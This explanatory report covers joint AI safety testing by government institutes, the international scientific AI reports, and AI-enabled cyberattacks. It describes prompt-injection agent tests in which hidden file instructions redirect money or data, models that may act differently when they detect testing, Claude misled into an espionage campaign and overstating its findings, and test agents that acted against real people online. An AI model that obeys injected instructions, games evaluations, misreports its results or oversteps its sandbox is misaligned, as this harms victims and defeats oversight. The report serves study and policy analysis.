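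The judge model was unreliable in some languages. Its ratings differed from those of human annotators on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu, but on 5 per cent or fewer in four of the ten languages. The most common reason was that an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the tested model raised legal concerns but explained what the test would need. The judge model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it.

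These figures come from one run per language, few annotators and imperfect translations, so small gaps between languages mean little. Vij and colleagues checked whether inconsistent grading caused the differences between English and other languages, and found that more than 80 per cent of the mismatches reflected real differences in what the model wrote.

The UK led a separate cyber strand, which tested Mistral Large. The institutes ran Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks, ten times in each of two languages, and made ten attempts at each of 13,000 prompts from a benchmark that France had developed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), contains no cyber scores. The members reported that they spent less time reconciling their results than in the pilot because they had agreed on prompts and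 software in advance.

### July 2025: agents, fraud and leaked data

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as email or a web browser. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise, in which nine members took part. Singapore's strand tested two agents, a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. All the tools were simulated, so nothing the agents did had real effects.

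The tasks were of three kinds. In some, the user asked for something harmful that the agent should refuse, such as obtaining a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a third party. The remaining tasks were innocent but risky, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contained a password.

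The closed model passed about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the open-weight model about 23 per cent. Even in their best languages, they passed 57 and 35 per cent, far below the best question-answering results of about 99 per cent in February. Seah and colleagues take this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, but note that the models and topics had changed.

The scores are low partly because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use the tools well enough to finish one. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks failed in execution. The open-weight model's score of 23 per cent therefore does not mean that it did harm in the other 77 per cent.

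A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. On the data-leak tasks, the open-weight model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canadian analysts concluded that the model had not recognised the danger and was worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. A government that relied on this pass rate could overestimate how safe later models will be.

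*International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the two models used to judge AI agents disagreed with human annotators on about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. In most languages the judge models were more lenient than the annotators. They classed as innocent a task that asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts. Some agents also seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to infer how they would behave in real use.

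### July 2025: how test settings changed cyber scores

The cyber strand examined how much a model's score depends on the tester's choices. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. The tests used two openly released models, called Model E and Model F.

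The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must find a hidden string of text by solving a security puzzle. Forty professional-level tasks came from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each model had ten attempts at every task, two ways to run commands on a computer and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

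The testers first varied the agent's instructions. In one variant they told it to reason in more detail, and in another they combined step-by-step reasoning with a worked example. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| | Standard prompt | More reasoning | Reasoning with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E, Intercode | 67.5 | 62.0 | 62.8 |
| Model F, Intercode | 56.5 | 55.6 | 50.8 |
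| Model E, Cybench | 10.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Model F, Cybench | 8.2 | not given | 7.7 |

The extra advice did not help, and scores on Intercode fell by up to 5.7 points. But when the institutes analysed all the settings together in one statistical model, they found no significant effect from the prompts. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. Model E would seem good at hacking if tested on Intercode but poor at it if tested on Cybench.

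Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had the clearest effect. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by 39 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. It tried more than twice as many distinct commands, but this did not help it solve the tasks. Model F hardly changed, possibly because other settings already limited its randomness. The summary of findings by Seah and colleagues, which UK AISI repeats, reverses these results, with Model F declining. The detailed results consistently show the decline in Model E, so the summary has probably swapped the labels.

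A larger token budget made almost no difference. Model E used up its budget in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it solved hardly any more tasks when the institutes doubled the limit to 5 million tokens. In the transcripts, it kept repeating the same plan after it had failed. Model F usually stopped long before it reached the limit. For both models, extra tokens stopped helping before 1 million. This finding applies only to these two models, and a more capable one might use a larger budget well.

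Removing a tool also had little effect on success, because the agents found workarounds. When they could no longer call Python directly, for example, they ran it from the command line. This took many more tokens, about 120 times as many for Model F on Intercode.

The agents often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. This happened on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks for Model E and 45 for Model F. The uncertainty in the average score shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so testers who want an average can stop after five.

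A model's average success rate may be the wrong measure for misuse, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider reporting this measure, known as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

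Finally, the institutes looked for faults in the test itself. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. In one task, the instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The agents could often have found another route, but such faults may still make a model look less capable than it is. In a test for dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is more serious than overestimating it.

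### Which misuse domains the tests covered

The Network tested cyber capabilities in February and July 2025, using puzzles with known solutions. A good score on these puzzles does not show that a model could break into a defended computer network. The institutes also did not compare people working with and without a model, so they did not measure uplift.

None of the exercises covered biology or disinformation. According to the Opinio Juris article, the UK institute has tested models extensively for chemical and biological risks, but outside the Network's joint exercises. The closest the exercises came to disinformation was a set of fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, which measured whether an agent would help deceive a victim, not whether a campaign could mislead the public.

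The UK and US institutes jointly tested two closed models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published joint reports on them in late 2024. Both reports covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The Claude report also covered safeguards. The institutes published scores and comparisons with earlier models but withheld privately written test questions. They mostly ran separate, complementary tests, so the reports gave a broader picture of each model than one institute could have produced, but they show little about whether the two institutes would have reached the same score on the same test.

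### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they run it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its typical performance
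- check transcripts or use other quality controls
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state uncertainty and design tests that reflect real use
- consider different languages and cultures

Several of these principles address problems found in the joint exercises. Following the third would have shown readers in 2024 why the American and British reading scores differed. But two institutes could follow all eight and still publish results that cannot be compared. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary". It also says that the US takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", aims that are not in the joint text.

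The open questions include what evaluators should do first when money is short, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. Two other questions bear directly on misuse. Members had not settled whether evaluators should use a risk model, which explains how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. Without one, it is hard to say what a 10 per cent score on Cybench implies about the risk to a hospital. Members had also not agreed on what to publish and what to withhold.

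The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It gives the most specific guidance so far on comparing results. It says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ when testing the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. It also recommends that evaluators record the settings, the model version, the company that served the model and whether safeguards were on.

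Testers should also avoid adjusting a test on the same questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, the Network recommends using a few questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. A small benchmark such as Cybench would then have only 8 to 12 tasks left for the final score, and each task would move it by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. The Network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

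The document does not cover much of the evidence that governments need about misuse, including uplift studies, attempts to break safeguards and assessments that require expert judgement. For agents, it mostly refers readers to other guidance, although it recommends a joint UK–US paper on analysing test logs. It also does not cover how to interpret results, which was among the Network's priorities at its launch. Two institutes that follow the document should find it easier to see why their scores differ, but they could still disagree about whether a score is alarming.

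Individual members have proposed answers to some of the open questions. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive material such as chemical, biological or cyber test data and methods of defeating safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute suggests that evaluators with few resources first ask which decision a test could change, then start with light tests. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, wants the institutes to take their methods to international standards bodies, which could spread them beyond the ten members.

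The Network's statements of February and July 2026 mention no fourth joint exercise. After meeting in Seoul that July, members planned to work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

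## How are the shared scientific reports made, and what authority do they have?

Governments have commissioned two scientific assessments of advanced AI, and both cover misuse. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit and is run from Britain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Neither report is binding, and neither text needed government approval.

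### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, as the UK government explained in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Britain, as host, asked Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two short updates came out between the full editions. The later one, the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reviews research on how to manage the risks.

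The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the principles and procedures for the first report, gives the Chair most of the power. The Chair chooses the writers and has the final decision on scope and wording. Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the nominees can't agree, the Chair decides, so a government can't force the removal of a sentence. Anyone who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

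Those rules applied to the first report, and officials were supposed to review them before later reports. The 2026 edition describes a similar division of labour, in which the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writing team had full discretion.

Governments nominated very different kinds of people. The July 2025 membership list for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Sony's chief technology officer (for Japan) and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. Depending on the nominee, a comment may be a government's position or a scientist's own opinion.

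For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. A group of senior researchers, the advisory panel, and reviewers from civil society and industry then read a combined draft. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the industry reviewers. These companies commented on an assessment of risks from their own products, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

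The writers summarise existing research and do not run tests themselves. They may cite work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves faster than journals do, but the rules require "high-quality sources" and openness about contributors' interests. The 2026 edition uses only evidence published before December 2025, so it leaves out classified intelligence and unpublished company data, which may be some of the best evidence of misuse.

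The report is not allowed to recommend policy, but its findings can be hard to distinguish from recommendations. Bengio and colleagues conclude that several layers of safeguards work better than one, and IISD reported this as a recommendation, although the report does not tell governments to require several layers.

### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

Twenty-nine countries had nominees on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries were:

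- in Europe and the Middle East, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Switzerland, Germany, the Netherlands, Ukraine, Türkiye, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
- in Asia and the Pacific, China, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Indonesia, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand
- in the Americas, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile
- in Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

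The United States is the only country on the July 2025 list that is missing from the final version. Bengio confirmed that the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign. It gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether it objected to the content or was withdrawing from international commitments more generally.

The other countries backed the report only in the sense that they took part. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, and China's nominee did not commit China to any finding. The American refusal to back the report changed little in its content, since American academics helped write it and American companies reviewed it. The refusal matters more for what happens afterwards, because most of the leading developers are American and officials from other countries can't hold the US government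 to findings it declined to support.

### How the UN panel works

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They first met in March and published their preliminary report less than four months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), each member promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave the secretariat money or in-kind support.

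| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, with the UK as commissioner | UN General Assembly resolution |
| Who selects the authors | The Chair | The General Assembly |
| Governments' role in the text | Their nominees comment on drafts | None described |
| Who decides the content | The Chair and writing team | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
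| Latest evidence | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| Scope | Risks at the frontier of AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military domain |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The UN panel's members come from 37 countries. Seventeen of those countries, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and the United States, had no nominee on the 2026 edition's advisory panel. The UN panel also covers subjects, such as bias and environmental damage, that Bengio and colleagues dropped when they narrowed their second edition to frontier risks, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work.

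The UN report adds less on misuse. It repeatedly cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, including for its central claim that policymakers must act before the evidence is complete. The two groups also overlap. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both members of the UN panel, were senior advisers on the 2026 edition, and Balaraman Ravindran, another member, was India's nominee in 2025. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

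Working on both reports gives Bengio unusual influence. He has the final say on one, but less control over the UN text, where he is one of 40 authors.

The need for consensus affects what the UN panel can publish. In the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, Ressa called the findings the floor of the members' concern rather than the ceiling, because people from so many backgrounds had to agree on them. That is plausible for the most alarming claims. But the need for agreement can also remove reassuring claims that some members dispute, so the risk could be lower than the report suggests.

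Consensus also hides disagreement. The panel is supposed to document where scientists differ, yet the preliminary report's disclaimer says only that no member is expected to endorse every point, without showing who objected to what. The panel does list seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies.

### How the judgement on malicious use changed

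The first full edition, published in January 2025, treated scams and fake intimate images as established harms. It described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as only gradually emerging, and noted that experts interpreted it very differently.

By February 2026 they were more confident about some of these risks. Bengio and colleagues write that real-world evidence for several risks "is growing", and their wording varies with the kind of evidence they have:

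- On cyberattacks, they write that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are "actively using" general-purpose AI.
- On manipulation, they describe real-world use as "documented but not yet widespread".
- On biological and chemical weapons, they report that developers "could not exclude the possibility" that new models would help novices.

The first two claims are about what people have done. The third is about what tests failed to rule out, so the risk could be large or very small.

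The UN panel used stronger language in July 2026, writing that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its examples include "novice private actors" who misuse AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and biotechnology, the same three domains as at Bletchley. On biological weapons, the panel reports that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold", but adds that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It is more certain than Bengio and colleagues that AI is increasing the risk, but no more certain how large the risk is.

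Some of this change may reflect new evidence, since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, after the second edition came out. Some may reflect different authors and a different way of reaching agreement. Readers can't tell from the two reports how much each cause contributed.

Neither executive summary gives a probability for any kind of misuse. The 2026 edition includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, but these concern AI's capabilities. When the UN panel's report came out, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, including through malicious users (United Nations (2026)). A government can accept that statement and still consider the risk too small to spend much money on.

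The two executive summaries also differ on who misuses AI. Bengio and colleagues mention state-associated attackers, while the UN summary refers to "criminals and bad actors". The UN panel's non-military mandate may partly explain this, since its members consider even chemical and biological misuse outside that mandate where it concerns the military. The only standing scientific assessment that every UN member receives would therefore largely exclude a state weapons programme that used AI.

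### What governments did with the UN report in Geneva

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. The programme, published in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, set aside one hour for the presentation before ministers and other officials spoke. Governments were not asked to vote on the report or endorse it, and they did neither.

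Attendance was high, though the counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

According to CADE, the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary were global AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. Misuse is not among them. Before the meeting, on 19 June, Bengio and Ressa had spoken to member states in New York, and Bengio told reporters that many of the questions there were about unequal access to AI, the concentration of power and national sovereignty. In both cities, governments seem to have been more interested in who controls AI than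 in who might misuse it, although a list of themes can't show what each delegation said.

The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. The panel's first full annual report should be ready in time to inform it, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Before then, the panel may publish shorter thematic briefs. It has suggested subjects including the environment, child safety, financial markets and whether governance instruments work. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation are not on the list, but the list is open, and the panel has said it will take on new tasks from member states. A group of governments could therefore ask for a brief on misuse.

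### Is this a climate panel for AI?

People often compare both reports with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The resemblance is partly deliberate, as the UK government said that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the International AI Safety Report's guiding principles. All three review existing research rather than produce their own, and leave policy decisions to governments.

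The main difference in procedure is that government delegates must approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, while neither AI report has such a step. Approval takes time and causes political fights over wording, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily reject it later.

At the July launch, Bengio defended the choice not to make recommendations. He argued that facts become distorted when people mix them with political preferences, and gave the disputes over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen those disputes advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa added that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it made no recommendations.

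An earlier proposal would have given up some of that independence to gain political support. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an Advisory Council that could change the report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed to each amendment. The council would also have approved the final text, by consensus if possible. The two-thirds rule would have prevented one country from blocking a finding, as it can under a consensus rule, but it would also have allowed a majority to weaken a well-supported finding it disliked, such as one about misuse by states.

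An AFP reporter raised a different objection at the launch, saying that the IPCC had also concentrated on explaining the science thirty years ago and that this had not worked. The reporter added that many IPCC experts had since told governments what to do, and asked whether a panel that can't give such advice is too limited. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy. But the Dialogue, to which the UN's AI panel reports, is a two-day meeting with no treaty behind it, and participants don't have to commit to anything. IPCC findings go to governments that meet every year under a climate convention to negotiate commitments.

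The comparison with climate science is weakest on data. Climate scientists can measure temperature and carbon dioxide themselves and check each other's results, while researchers who study AI misuse depend heavily on the companies that build the models. The UN panel's members write that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Their section on Mythos, for example, relies partly on Anthropic's announcement and a blog post by Mozilla, which had used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser.

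Both reports also warn that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Climate scientists do not face this problem when they measure the atmosphere.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. IPCC assessments take several years, which suits climate science because the basic physics stays the same. The February 2026 edition of the AI report came out two months before Mythos, so its assessment of cyber risk did not cover the most important model of that spring. The UN panel included Mythos, but its figures stop in May. On the day the panel published, a reporter pointed out that the US government had restored access to Mythos and another suspended model the night before.

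Short updates and thematic briefs can reduce this delay, and both groups have adopted them. Getting access to data is harder. Ressa told reporters that independent evaluators need direct access to AI systems, with protection for users' privacy. Neither group can compel a company to provide that access.

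## What has cooperation on AI-enabled cyberattacks achieved?

Governments have much better evidence about AI-enabled cyberattacks than they had at the Bletchley summit, and some issue joint warnings, but they have accepted almost no obligations to one another. Much of the evidence comes from companies that catch attackers using their models and from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated networks. The UN cybercrime convention, the most closely related treaty, does not mention AI. The US order of June 2026 that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models was in force for 18 days.

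### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was using its programming tool Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. The company named the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over ten days it banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and contacted authorities.

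Human operators chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. At a few points the operators approved its next step: moving from scouting to attack, using stolen credentials and making the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

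That estimate leaves out a large part of the human effort. In two examples that Anthropic gives, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, and Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied about 1 to 14 per cent of the time. But people also had to build the software that gave Claude its tasks and kept track of them, which Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop was the hardest part (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He thought that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

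The GTG-1002 case is therefore good evidence that AI lets a skilled group do more, but weak evidence that it lets novices carry out espionage. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks on this scale, but this group had the expertise to build its own system. It also needed expertise to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

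Outside experts disagreed about how much the case proved. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were familiar and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* made the same criticism. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really speeded up.

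Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This may be the right way to handle sensitive details, but a country without such an agreement has to rely on someone else to pass the details on.

The attribution to China also rests on evidence that outsiders have not fully seen. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited China's security ministry, and activity that kept office hours and paused for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose owner was likely to notice, and wondered whether the group wanted publicity. The group may simply have used Claude because it was the best tool for the job.

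### The attacks of late 2026

A year later the problem had spread beyond one group and one company. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI models to automate break-ins. Its author had published it in July for authorised security testing, and attackers had adopted it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that intruders used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also reached more than 2,250 customer organisations through a single backup service. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

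ARTEX has no model of its own and works with American and Chinese ones. The FBI examined copies that attackers were running and found Chinese models most often, especially DeepSeek's low-cost Flash family. Those models showed no visible guardrails when users described their work as security testing. A group that Anthropic linked to China had used an American model in 2025, while the attackers who targeted South Korean banks and others in 2026 used ARTEX, which ran mostly on Chinese models, so neither country could have prevented both by regulating its own developers. ARTEX's creator removed it from GitHub in October, but other people's copies still circulate.

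Governments were victims too. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November. Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an attack enabled by AI tools had forced some welfare and pensions services offline. *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (WXXI News, 2026) reports all three incidents and notes that Canada neither named the attackers nor linked its case to the other two.

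These statements show that governments now tell the public about such attacks within weeks, but they are weaker evidence of what AI contributed. Canada said only that the activity "appears" to involve AI-enabled tools, and that many of the underlying techniques were well known, though AI made them faster. A skilled team without AI might have broken into the same systems, but more slowly.

### What the UK institute's tests found

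Testing models before release can give governments earlier warning than incidents do. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over on its own. Its first such range, The Last Ones, represents a small company. A model must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*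 (2026) described a much harder range, with stronger security and no route planted by the designers.

| Results published | Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower, with industrial equipment | 3 of 10 |
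| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every run that finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together, since chance alone could easily produce a gap between 3 and 6 successes. The Zero Energy results are clearer, because a model that succeeds in 12 of 12 independent attempts probably has a true success rate above 78 per cent on that range, the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence. Models went from solving The Last Ones to solving Zero Energy in about eight months, and AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the harder range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

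The fastest run took five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker can afford many attempts at $168 each.

AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold.

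Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The margin is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI gave models a small budget on these tasks to keep results comparable over the years, although this understates the models' ability.

### What a simulation does not show

The Last Ones has no defenders, the model starts with access to the network, and nothing happens if it triggers an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences.

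Zero Energy answered only part of that question. Its computers had automated protection, but no security team was watching the network and responding. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' networks, had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

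Other limits mean the tests could understate the danger. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve a model's results. AISI called its December findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). However, the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show capabilities that ordinary customers may not be able to use.

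The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, even in its hardest test, which also did not measure their value for defence. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, about trials of frontier models in the government's own cyber defence, notes that synthetic tests give a limited understanding of real use.

The supply of this evidence is also easily interrupted. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls with help from the NCSC, and was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October. Few other governments could have run such tests in its place. The United Nations panel writes that most countries,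 including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The Network's joint exercises could not replace AISI's tests because they used older models and puzzles with known answers.

The two international scientific reports agree that attackers already use AI, but both came out before the Zero Energy tests. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, a rate close to AISI's estimates for cyber tasks. Neither report gives the number of successful attacks this growth has caused.

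### The UN norms and the Global Mechanism

The oldest part of this international cooperation predates frontier AI. In 2015 a UN group of government experts drafted eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Among other things, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. They should also respond when a state under attack asks for help, and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

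The norms do not mention AI, but they describe what states do rather than which tools they use, so an AI-assisted attack on a power grid breaches them as much as any other. Their main weaknesses predate AI. They are not binding, and a government can claim that it did not know what a group on its territory was doing. They also do not prohibit espionage, so GTG-1002 would fall largely outside them even if every government accepted Anthropic's account.

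AI makes one of the norms, on responding to requests for help, harder to follow. A request may take days to pass from a victim to its government, then to a foreign ministry and on to a technical team abroad, while some ARTEX intruders needed less than three hours.

In July 2025 governments agreed to replace a temporary UN working group with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which carries on the norms. The working group's final report discusses AI as an emerging threat, so the Mechanism can take up the subject. But it works by consensus and cannot order a state to do anything. The most practical thing it inherited is a directory, opened in 2024, of diplomatic and technical contacts in each participating government, which officials can use to find out whom to call in a crisis.

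Diplomats may also reuse the norms in talks on military AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines what those talks could learn from the norms. Reusing them could help address attacks by military units, which the UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue do not cover.

### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is the only one of these instruments that creates legal duties. Its parties must criminalize breaking into or interfering with computer systems. They must also preserve and share electronic evidence, and keep a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests. About 70 states signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The duties begin only after 40 states have ratified the convention.

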